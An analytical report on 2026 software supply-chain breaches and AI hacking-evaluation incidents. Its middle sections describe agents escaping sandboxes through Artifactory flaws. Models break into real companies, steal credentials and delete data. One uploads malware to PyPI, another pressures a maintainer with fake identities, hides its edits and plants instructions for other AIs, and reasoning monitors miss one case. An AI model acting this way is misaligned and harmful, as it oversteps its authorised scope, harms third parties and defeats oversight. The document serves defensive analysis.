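On 19 March 2026, attackers compromised Trivy, a scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to make their releases safer. LiteLLM's build system did not pin Trivy to a fixed version, and it ran the scanner in an environment that also held long-lived keys for publishing LiteLLM. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that a compromised copy of Trivy probably gave the attackers those keys. On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. These versions collected passwords and keys from the machines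 that installed them.

The malware was discovered partly by luck. The security company Trend Micro reports that a programming error in it crashed a machine, and that better-written malware might have gone unnoticed. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first user report arrived 79 minutes after the upload, and 12 more followed. PyPI quarantined the package 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload and contacted LiteLLM's maintainers, who replaced their keys, warned users and released a clean version on 30 March.

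LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives a much shorter exposure than PyPI does, about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more plausible because PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, and at LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, 40 minutes would account for only 68,000. LiteLLM also advises anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day to check their machines, which is more cautious than its estimate.

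PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs fetched the newest version. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image avoided the compromise because the image used pinned versions.

### Stolen access: Context.ai and Vercel

Context.ai sells AI agents for office work. In June 2025 it released a consumer product whose agents could act in a user's other applications. At least one employee of the sandbox company Vercel signed up with a work account and granted the product "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but its Google Workspace settings let the employee grant them.

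Context.ai then held an OAuth token, a credential that lets one service act on a person's behalf in another without needing the person's password. The token usually keeps working after the password changes.

Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) traces the attack to malware that infected a Context.ai employee's computer in about February 2026. In March the attacker entered Context.ai's systems on AWS. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the company stopped the intrusion, hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one affected customer and shut the product down. The company did not realise that the attacker had probably copied users' tokens. The attacker used one of those tokens to get into a Vercel employee's Google account, then reached Vercel's internal systems and read some customers' environment variables, which are settings where developers often store keys for other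 services.

Vercel (2026) disclosed the breach on 19 April, and Context.ai learned of the stolen tokens from Vercel that day. Vercel told the customers it had identified so far that they should replace their keys. It later found and notified a few more, and closed the incident on 16 October.

One customer reported on X that OpenAI had alerted them earlier, on 10 April, to a leaked API key that existed only on Vercel. Trend Micro points out that this is a single report and doesn't show that Vercel knew of the breach by then. The report still suggests that a firm should replace a key as soon as any company warns that it has leaked, without waiting for the host to confirm a breach.

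The attacker could read only variables customers had not marked as "sensitive", and that marking was off by default. A small firm running an agent on Vercel could therefore have had its model API key stolen because someone at Vercel tried an office assistant. Deleting the firm's Vercel account would not have disabled the key, which would work until the service that issued it cancelled it.

The breach could have spread through the widely used npm packages that Vercel publishes. An attacker who could alter them would have reached developers who had never been Vercel customers. Vercel checked the packages with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket, and found no tampering.

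### A flaw in boundary software: Artifactory

In 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through Artifactory, a JFrog product that fetches packages from public registries and keeps copies. OpenAI used it in sandboxes for training its models and for testing how well they could attack computer systems. OpenAI ran Artifactory on its own infrastructure but still relied partly on JFrog's code to separate its agents from the internet.

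OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

- **26 May 2026:** Agents in a training run reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. An internal team noticed some disallowed internet access around that time.
- **27 June:** A security alert led staff to a cybersecurity test whose agents were misusing Artifactory. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
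- **5 July:** After an outage, OpenAI found that someone or something had gained administrator control of Artifactory, and took that copy offline.
- **6 July:** OpenAI reported a flaw to JFrog. Cybersecurity tests resumed the next day.
- **8 July:** Agents began using a different flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems while looking for answers to the test.
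- **19 July:** Another alert prompted OpenAI to investigate.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and began containment, which included removing Artifactory from the test environment.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Hugging Face was harmed because OpenAI had relied on JFrog's software to contain its agents, not because Hugging Face had trusted JFrog.

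The agents also used an application that a customer was running on Modal, another sandbox company, as a base for the attack. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised. Modal's isolation worked, but the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet.

JFrog fixed the flaws, protected its cloud customers and told customers who run Artifactory themselves to upgrade. Willison notes that the release notes for version 7.161.15 list eight flaws credited to OpenAI. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) says OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event". JFrog doesn't identify that event, and the description doesn't fit OpenAI's dates well. Agents first got out through Artifactory on 26 May, and OpenAI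 reported the problem to JFrog nearly six weeks later, on 6 July. The long delay was in recognising the problem, and a supplier can't shorten that delay by writing patches faster.

### The odds with 270 packages

Suppose, for illustration only, that the invoice firm's software contains 270 packages, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of compromise in a year. The probability that all 270 stay clean is 0.9999^270, or about 97.3%, so the probability of at least one compromise is about 2.7% in a year and about 13% over five years.

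This calculation wrongly treats each compromise as independent. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces one campaign from Trivy on 19 March, through npm packages and tools from the security company Checkmarx, to LiteLLM on 24 March and the telnyx package on 27 March. PyPI explains that such campaigns continue because malware steals publishing keys from developers, which attackers then use to compromise more packages. Once Trivy was compromised, LiteLLM's risk that week was far above any yearly average.

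Packages can also share maintainers. If 27 people each maintained ten of the firm's packages, and each person's account had a 1 in 10,000 chance of compromise, the chance of any compromise would fall to about 0.27%, but each compromised account would give the attacker ten packages. If the 270 packages were independent, the chance of two or more being compromised in a year would be about 0.04%, so shared accounts make that outcome about seven times as likely.

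The firm's risk also depends on how often it installs software. A firm that installed the newest LiteLLM once a month, at a random time, would have had about a 1 in 300 chance of doing so while the malicious versions were available. If it instead installed LiteLLM in a new sandbox for each of 2,000 invoices a month, evenly spaced, about seven of those installs would have fallen in that period. Fresh sandboxes keep one supplier's code away from another's invoice, but without pinned versions, each new sandbox is another chance to install a malicious release.

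### Agents choose packages and tools themselves

Coding agents often install packages without the pause in which a person might notice a misspelled name or an unfamiliar address. Bagmar and Saraf tested nine pairings of a model with a harness, the program that carries out the model's commands, on projects whose setup instructions listed unsafe packages. The agents nearly always caught obvious misspellings of well-known package names, but nearly all the agents installed packages from untrusted sources.

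The harness mattered as much as the model. With an untrusted source on the local machine, the same model caught the problem in all ten runs through one harness but in only 9 of 30 runs through others. With an external source, the other harnesses did better. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will catch the same problems in a different harness. Warnings in the prompt helped only with the danger they named. A fixed program that checked names, sources and versions before installation closed most of the gap.

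Agents also make bad package choices when nobody is attacking them. *YUL* (2026) found that coding agents chose outdated packages in 29% of runs with Anthropic's Opus and 39% with DeepSeek, because the models recalled old version numbers from training. Old versions can contain flaws that later ones fix. *PackMonitor* (2026) cites an earlier study of older models in which 19.7% of recommended packages did not exist. An attacker can register a package under such a name and wait for an agent to install it.

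Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as "send an email", and may run on the developer's machine or somebody else's. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Among those with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, 40.6% had done so silently, and 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name. Most such changes are probably ordinary development. But the protocol doesn't alert existing users when a server changes host, so a hijacking looks the same to them as an honest move.

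Developers have fewer ways to check MCP servers than they have to check ordinary packages. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found no standard configuration file that a scanner could read and no database of known flaws in the servers. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) found that 73% of the 127 installation guides it surveyed included instructions to run code straight from GitHub without checking that it was intact.

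In September 2025, a developer copied a genuine MCP server for sending email and published it on npm as "postmark-mcp". The Hacker News (2025) reports that from version 1.0.16 the package secretly sent a copy of every email to the developer's server. An agent using it would still have seen its emails go out normally. The package had 1,643 downloads before the developer deleted it. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* describes a later case in which an entry in the official MCP registry linked to a clean package and to a GitHub repository containing malicious code, so a scan of the package alone would have found nothing.

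Agents also hold credentials while reading text written by strangers. The LiteLLM malware looked for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, which developers give agents so that they can work. An attacker who can't compromise any supplier can still try to persuade the agent to install something. Bagmar and Saraf cite a study by Qu and colleagues in which well-defended coding agents never carried out openly malicious instructions, but the same payload succeeded 11.6% to 33.5% of the time when hidden in documentation.

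### Which defences work against which route?

Four common defences are version pinning, signed provenance, delayed updates and short-lived credentials. Most were designed to stop malicious packages, and two can make flaws in boundary software worse.

| Defence | Malicious package or tool | Stolen access to a connected service | Flaw in boundary software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | Strong if the chosen version is clean | No help | Harmful if it keeps a flawed version in place |
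| Signed provenance | Helps if earlier releases had it too | No help | No help, because the flawed release is genuine |
| Delayed updates | Strong if someone finds the attack during the delay | No help | Harmful if it delays the fix |
| Short-lived credentials | Protect the publisher's keys and make stolen keys less useful | Strong, unless the attacker can renew them | Limit what an escaped agent can use |

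**Version pinning** would have kept the malicious LiteLLM off the invoice firm's machines. It works best with a lock file, which records a checksum (a kind of fingerprint) for every package, including dependencies of dependencies. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` records only names and versions, so it doesn't produce a proper lock file.

Pinning a package to a fixed version matters even after a careful review. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes the security company SafeDep's demonstration using a skill, a bundle of instructions and scripts for an agent. A reviewer could approve a harmless script that used an unpinned package, and the package's author could later publish a malicious version. Pinning would keep the script on the earlier version and take little effort. But a developer can't pin an MCP server that someone else runs, because its operator can replace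 the code at any time.

**Signed provenance** is a cryptographic record of which project and build process produced a release. It can expose an upload that skipped the project's normal process, as the malicious LiteLLM releases did. But the user needs an earlier record to compare the release with, and LiteLLM adopted PyPI's provenance system only after the attack. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found that only 17.5% of attacked npm packages had earlier evidence of this kind.

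Santos-Grueiro also tested a rule in the package manager pnpm that rejects any release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. The rule caught 17 malicious releases, but attackers could have got 15 of them past it by adding evidence. It also blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages, 14 of them because of a single security fix that its maintainers had published by hand. The rule would not help against an attacker who takes over the build process, because that attacker can produce valid provenance.

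**Delayed updates**, or cooldowns, have better evidence behind them. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction of 12 attacks with stolen publishing credentials, a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of 41 malicious releases. PyPI gives three days as an example setting. Some attacks last longer than a day. OX Security found two malicious npm packages that stayed up for three days.

Delaying the installation of new releases works only if somebody finds the malware in the meantime. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) explains that the delay allows time for detection tools and community reports to work. If every developer waited three days, scanners could still examine new releases, but fewer machines would install them early, so there would be fewer crashes to reveal malware like LiteLLM's.

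Routine updates to boundary software can wait a few days, but security fixes should not, because attackers may exploit the flaw in the meantime. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42016* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government database, shows that one Artifactory flaw became public on 27 July. On 11 September, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers were exploiting, according to the Canadian Cyber Centre's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). Anyone still running the old version by then was at risk. The update tools Dependabot and Renovate exempt security fixes from update delays by default.

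**Short-lived credentials** are the only one of the four that helps with stolen access. If Context.ai's tokens had expired within an hour and the attacker couldn't renew them, they would probably have been useless by the time the attacker tried them on Vercel. LiteLLM has started replacing its permanent publishing keys with temporary ones for the same reason. In the Artifactory case, the agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, many of which would have expired if they had been temporary. But expiry doesn't stop an attacker who can issue new credentials, as some of OpenAI's agents learned to do in Artifactory.

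The invoice firm can pin the version of its PDF library, wait three days before routine updates and stop employees from connecting new apps to work accounts without approval, but it can't patch its sandbox provider's package proxy or find out which one the provider uses. Building the library into the sandbox image would at least keep the agent's code away from that proxy.

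## Why do failures arise between layers?

OpenAI's agents had to exploit a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Between January and July 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google also reached it during tests, but they needed no exploit because the test machines were already online. All four companies had hired the same testing firm, Irregular.

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can attack computers. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides a piece of text (the flag) on a machine in a simulated network and tells the model to break in and find it. Irregular builds these networks and runs the exercises, typically thousands of them in two or three days. It supplies the closed environment in which an AI company's model acts, roughly as E2B does for the invoice firm.

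### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude broke into the systems of a total of three real organisations. Each time, Anthropic's prompt had told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access.

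Four of the six runs used Claude Opus 4.7 and the same exercise. Irregular had invented a company for the model to attack, but the company's name matched the address of a real website. When Claude couldn't reach the simulated company, it found the real one, broke in and took credentials. It also got into a database with several hundred rows of live data and, according to a later assessment by Anthropic, deleted records. In all four runs, the model worked out that the company was real and carried on.

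In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 read a made-up company's instructions for new programmers, which told them to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. Claude inferred that the company's machines would install any package it published under that name. To open a PyPI account, it needed an email address, which required a phone number. After failing to get money for a phone number, it found a free email service that PyPI accepted and uploaded its malware. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them. Claude's code stole credentials from the scanner, and Claude used them to get further into the security company's systems.

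In the third incident, an unreleased research model couldn't reach its intended target. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application, using credentials from an exposed debug page and SQL injection. It then noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic's first search had missed some transcripts. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

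### Four companies and one testing firm

Anthropic told Irregular about the break-ins on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar case (OpenAI, 2026). Meta confirmed its own case in early August and later added details (EconoTimes, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*). Google was last (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

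| Company | When it happened | What the model did | When the company confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January to July at the latest | Broke into several organisations' systems in seven runs | 30 July; fourth incident in September |
| OpenAI | Not public | Broke into a website that shared its name with the fictional target, and used credentials it found | 4 August |
| Meta | Early July | Exploited a flaw, read information and changed a website's database | 5 August |
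| Google | May | Guessed passwords in one case; used credentials from a public code repository in two | 18 September |

Neither Irregular nor its customers noticed the break-ins at the time. Anthropic's January incident went undetected for about seven months and Google's for about two. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why the logs did not reveal the problem. Hacking tests produce logs full of hacking, so ordinary monitoring software flags the permitted attacks too. The harmful actions occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced runs, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs, for example, would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six bad ones.

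But a single request from a test machine to an outside website would have shown that the machine was online, and nobody would have needed to read a transcript to find the cause.

### "Misunderstanding" or "misconfiguration"?

Anthropic's July post first attributes the open connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", and later to a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. Meta's spokesperson, whom Willison (2026) quotes, mentioned only "a misconfiguration by Irregular". OpenAI also called it a misconfiguration. Google said it had worked with its partner on changes to the partner's testing.

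A misconfiguration is a setting that departs from an agreed plan, and someone can correct it in minutes. In a misunderstanding, the companies never really agreed on a plan, so each may have set up its own part as it intended.

There is evidence for both explanations. According to EconoTimes, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said on 3 November that Irregular had not configured the isolation controls for the tests, and cited time pressure. But a source told Axios that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that such tests typically had internet access. Irregular considers controlled internet access essential for some realistic exercises, and the first lesson it lists is to communicate more clearly about how each test is set up. An Irregular engineer who saw an open connection might therefore have thought it was normal. Both explanations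 are probably partly right, with the unclear agreement making the missing setting harder to notice.

Irregular presents the problem as narrow. It traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario" and describes the later disclosures as "not materially separate incidents" from Anthropic's. Its spokesperson called the cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

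This is a plausible description of the cause, since open internet access explains every case, but it doesn't fit Anthropic's description of the exercises. Anthropic used a different fictional scenario in each of its first three incidents, and the target shared its name with a real website in only one of them. Correcting that name would not have stopped Mythos 5 from uploading malware to PyPI.

### Why the safeguards were off

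Released models normally run behind classifiers that block hacking. The AI companies switched these off or weakened them for the tests, because a test with the classifiers on would partly measure the classifiers rather than the model's own ability. The Claude models still had their safety training, but safety otherwise depended on containment. Anthropic acknowledges that running a model this way "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

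Anthropic later found that the classifiers protecting its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July. So it had an effective safeguard but removed it because another company's safeguard seemed to make it unnecessary. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment.

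Turning classifiers off is a reasonable way to measure a dangerous ability, but it should require proof that the environment is closed. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked how the company authorises weaker guardrails during tests and how it contains its models.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Computer scientists have a method for finding this kind of mistake before a system runs. Cliff Jones and others developed it in the early 1980s to prove that programs running at the same time would not interfere with one another. For each component, an engineer writes down an assumption about its surroundings and the guarantee it delivers if that assumption holds. The usual notation is:

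*⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩*

This means that component *M* delivers guarantee *G* wherever assumption *A* is true. Two components combine safely if one guarantees what the other assumes:

1. *⟨true⟩ M₁ ⟨A⟩*: the first component delivers *A* in any surroundings.
2. *⟨A⟩ M₂ ⟨G⟩*: the second component delivers *G* if *A* holds.
3. Together, *M₁* and *M₂* therefore deliver *G* in any surroundings.

In these tests, *M₁* was Irregular's network and *A* was "no traffic can leave". *M₂* was Claude without its classifiers, and *G* was "no outside system comes to harm". The second line was true, because a model that can't reach outside systems can't harm them, however badly it behaves. It remained true even in the runs that went wrong, because "if *A*, then *G*" isn't violated when *A* is false. Anthropic could have examined its own half of the arrangement for months without finding the error, because the false line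 was the first one, which concerned another company's machines.

Failures can also arise when one layer guarantees less than another assumes. AWS's AgentCore Sandbox mode blocked ordinary web traffic but allowed DNS lookups, which can carry data out, so customers were wrong if they assumed that no data could leave.

Two companies can also rely on each other. Irregular gave the models the internal addresses of their targets, and wrote in its post that some attacked an outside website "despite receiving no such instructions". If Irregular expected the models to keep to those addresses while its customers expected the network to contain the models, each side was relying on the other. The rule above doesn't cover this case. Other rules do, but only if both guarantees hold at the start and neither component is the first to break its own. Irregular's network was open before the models did anything.

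The companies did not publish lists of their assumptions, but their accounts support the following reconstruction for Anthropic's tests.

| Layer | Assumption | Intended guarantee | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's network | Staff have switched on isolation, and the target's name is fictional | Attacks reach only simulated machines | The network was open, and one name belonged to a real website |
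| Anthropic's prompt | The network is closed | The model understands its situation | The prompt misinformed the model |
| The model's safety training | The model can tell which systems are real and which it may attack | The model leaves real systems alone | One of the three models in the July disclosure stopped, after breaking in |
| Anthropic's classifiers | The closed network makes them unnecessary | None, because they were off | Nothing blocked the attacks |
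| Log review by both companies | Harm will appear in a sample, and finding it can wait | Staff discover harmful actions | Discovery took up to seven months |

The prompt may have made the incidents worse than if it had not mentioned the internet. It led the models to treat signs of a real system as realistic details of a simulation. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the machines' clocks showed the year 2026.

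Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody has left the network open, which is when the limit matters most, the claim is false but the instruction still applies. The instruction works only if the model obeys it.

### Accidents in which every part works

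Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that investigators focus too much on finding the part that broke. Many accidents in complex systems come from unsafe interactions between parts that all worked as specified.

One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The most probable cause was a brief signal that sensors in the lander's legs sent when the legs unfolded. The software, following its specification, interpreted the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Engineers knew that the sensors could produce such signals, but finding the problem required checking how the software would interpret them, rather than checking the sensors and the software separately.

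Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Every controller, human or machine, acts on a model of the system it controls, and accidents can follow when that model is wrong. In the Irregular tests, Anthropic's staff thought the network was closed, Irregular's staff thought the company name was unused, and Claude usually reasoned as if the real internet were simulated. Each made decisions that would have been fairly harmless if their belief had been correct.

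The theory fits these incidents only partly, because some components did fail. According to Lahav, Irregular had not configured its isolation controls. The models also behaved worse than Anthropic first thought. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the training that should make a model behave as its makers intend). In September it withdrew much of that judgement and concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated.

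Anthropic reached this conclusion partly by rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the evidence that the system was real became clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model that had stopped by itself usually continued when Anthropic reran it, so its restraint in the July account may have been luck.

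Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the shared cause makes this a problem of managing a supplier, not of four companies losing control of their models. That explains why the incidents happened at the same testing firm, but not why a model that knew it was attacking a real company continued. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google did not consider Gemini's behavior misalignment, and Gemini did stop once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies. But Anthropic also reached a reassuring conclusion at first, then changed it after closer study.

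### The AI Security Institute's test

An incident in the same week at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, fits Leveson's theory better. According to the Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran a capture-the-flag challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the model providers' classifiers.

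In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. The Institute counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then used several fake identities to pressure one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files to real people and tried to plant instructions for other AI systems. Another agent left public messages on GitHub, and later agents found them and reused its accounts.

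These attempts failed. A maintainer rejected the code, and the Institute found no evidence of harm, though it says the margin was narrow in several cases.

The prompt named the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not. OpenAI reports that the prompt did not explain how the agents could use the internet. The Institute intended the connection for downloading tools, but the agents had a working connection, a difficult goal and no rule against contacting strangers. The Institute says that such a rule had not clearly seemed necessary for models with safety training. In effect, it assumed that the models would observe this limit without being told.

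The Institute also made mistakes unrelated to scope. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going outside the intended task. Faulty prompts can't fully explain the overstepping, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

The Institute discovered the problem much faster than Irregular and its customers did. On 28 July, three days after the behavior began, the Institute's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The Institute ran both the tests and the network, so staff who saw the strange traffic could find its cause and stop it without first contacting another company.

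By 1 October the Institute was able to resume most of its evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the Institute had tightened internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran, and changed how it designs them.

### Five kinds of boundary gap

A boundary gap is a risk that no layer handles, because each party assumes another is handling it or because their assumptions conflict. The 2026 incidents involved five kinds of boundary gap, and one incident can involve several.

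| Kind of gap | Example from 2026 | What could have closed it |
|---|---|---|
| False assumption | Anthropic's prompt described an open network as closed | Testing the connection before each run |
| Unowned check | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular made sure that the network was closed | Naming the person or program that must run the test |
| Unclear scope | The Institute's agents had internet access but no rules for using it | A list of permitted uses, with network limits to match |
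| Output trusted by the next component | A security company's scanner ran Claude's package where it could steal credentials | Running unknown packages with no credentials within reach |
| Late notification | The public learned of Google's case seven weeks after Anthropic's | Agreed deadlines and contacts for reporting incidents |

A false assumption and a check that nobody is responsible for often occur together, but they need different remedies. Anthropic could have corrected its prompt after a single test of the network, but it would still have needed somebody to repeat the test whenever Irregular changed the environment. CoSAI's rule of one accountable party would help here if somebody had put the test on the list of duties. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* points out that the contracts are not public, so outsiders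 can't tell whether either company had promised to test the network.

A check can go out of date even when someone is responsible for it. Irregular normally searches for real companies with the same name before it uses an invented one, but in this case it missed the little-known website. It now plans to repeat the search before each run, because someone can register a matching address at any time.

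A well-isolated component can still produce dangerous output. In July 2026, the security company Pillar published findings in which a later component trusted an AI agent's output too readily. Safeguards can also trust a model's output too readily. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

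Notification can be delayed at several stages. The Institute contained its incident on 28 July but, according to OpenAI, did not tell OpenAI until 3 August. Irregular told the AI companies about its problem in late July. On 7 August it declined to tell Martin whether other customers had the same problem, and Google's case became public only on 18 September. In a post that EconoTimes dates to August, Irregular claimed that "all relevant customers" had already commented publicly, but Google had not.

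Waiting can be reasonable while a company identifies the victims and fixes the flaw. The affected organisations need to know first, and Google says it made sure all three did. But other customers of the same provider also need to know, since they may depend on the same faulty layer and can't search their own logs for a problem they haven't heard of. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommended coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. These voluntary US government practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

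The invoice firm could have a boundary gap even without an outside provider. Its programmer might assume that the employee who releases payments checks each bank account against the firm's records, while the employee assumes that the agent has already done so. The firm could then pay a criminal even though both people did their jobs as they understood them. An automatic check in the firm's own code closes this gap.

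The firm's sandbox needs a similar check. Before copying in an invoice, the firm's software should request a page from an outside server and stop if it gets a reply. The check then happens on every run without anyone having to remember it.

### Acting as if the responsibility were Anthropic's alone

In its July post, Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a good rule for deciding what to repair. If a company treats every check as its own, no check is left without an owner, and the duplicated work is usually small. If Anthropic and Irregular both test the same connection, for example, they waste a few seconds.

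The rule also led Anthropic to change more than the faulty setting. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- Keep the sandbox off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation begins.
- Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the exercise has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for one elsewhere.
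- State which targets and actions are in scope.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes out of scope.

Blaming only Irregular would also have given Anthropic less reason to examine its models. A closed network would have prevented the break-ins, but the models would still have been reckless the next time a safeguard failed.

Anthropic's statement concerns repairs, however, and doesn't commit the company to accepting blame or paying anyone. The same post attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between two companies.

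One company also can't do every job. Only Irregular knew which other customers had used the same environment, so only it could warn them all. Anthropic's statement would have created a new gap if it had led Irregular to relax, but Irregular seems to have become more careful. It expanded its manual review of test runs and set up a team to challenge its own assumptions about containment. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

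Anthropic also has more power over its suppliers than most developers do. It can refuse to send an unreleased model to a testing firm that won't accept its practices, but E2B is unlikely to change how it works for a customer that spends $150 a month. The invoice firm can still take full responsibility for the assumptions it can test, such as whether the network is closed. It can't test whether E2B isolates its customers from one another, which is another reason to put only one invoice in each sandbox.

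## How much safety does another provider's layer add?

Anthropic conceded after the 2026 break-ins that it had relied largely on one layer. The usual remedy, which engineers call defence in depth, is to add more layers, preferably from different companies so that one company's mistake can't defeat them all. OpenAI lists defence in depth as a core principle of its safety work, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025). *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) recommends combining input filters, tool restrictions, output screening and sandboxes, and asserts that each layer "operates independently". If the layers tend to fail together, an extra one adds much less safety than it would if they were independent.

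### Three layers that each miss 5%

Suppose three layers each miss 5% of the harmful actions an agent attempts. If they fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the others, the chance that all three miss the same action is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same rule and says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

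Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to allow for failures that aren't independent. It assumes that a share of each layer's failures, called β (beta), has a common cause that defeats every layer at once. If each of *n* layers misses a fraction *q* of harmful actions, the chance that all of them miss is:

*βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ*

With a common share of 10%, the calculation for three layers is:

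1. The common cause defeats all three: 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005.
2. Each layer also misses some actions for reasons of its own: 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045.
3. All three miss for separate reasons: 0.045³ ≈ 0.00009.
4. The total is about 0.0051, or 1 in 200.

That is about 40 times worse than 1 in 8,000. The 5% and 10% are illustrative, but the pattern holds for other values.

| Layers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a 10% common share |
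|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 142 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 196 |
| 4 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 200 |

The fourth layer adds almost no safety, because the common cause makes it fail too. Halving the share of failures that have a common cause, to 5%, would help far more, cutting the chance that all three layers fail from 1 in 196 to about 1 in 380.

If 1% of the invoice firm's 2,000 monthly invoices led its agent to attempt something harmful, one attempt would get past three independent layers about every 33 years. With the 10% share, one would get past about every ten months.

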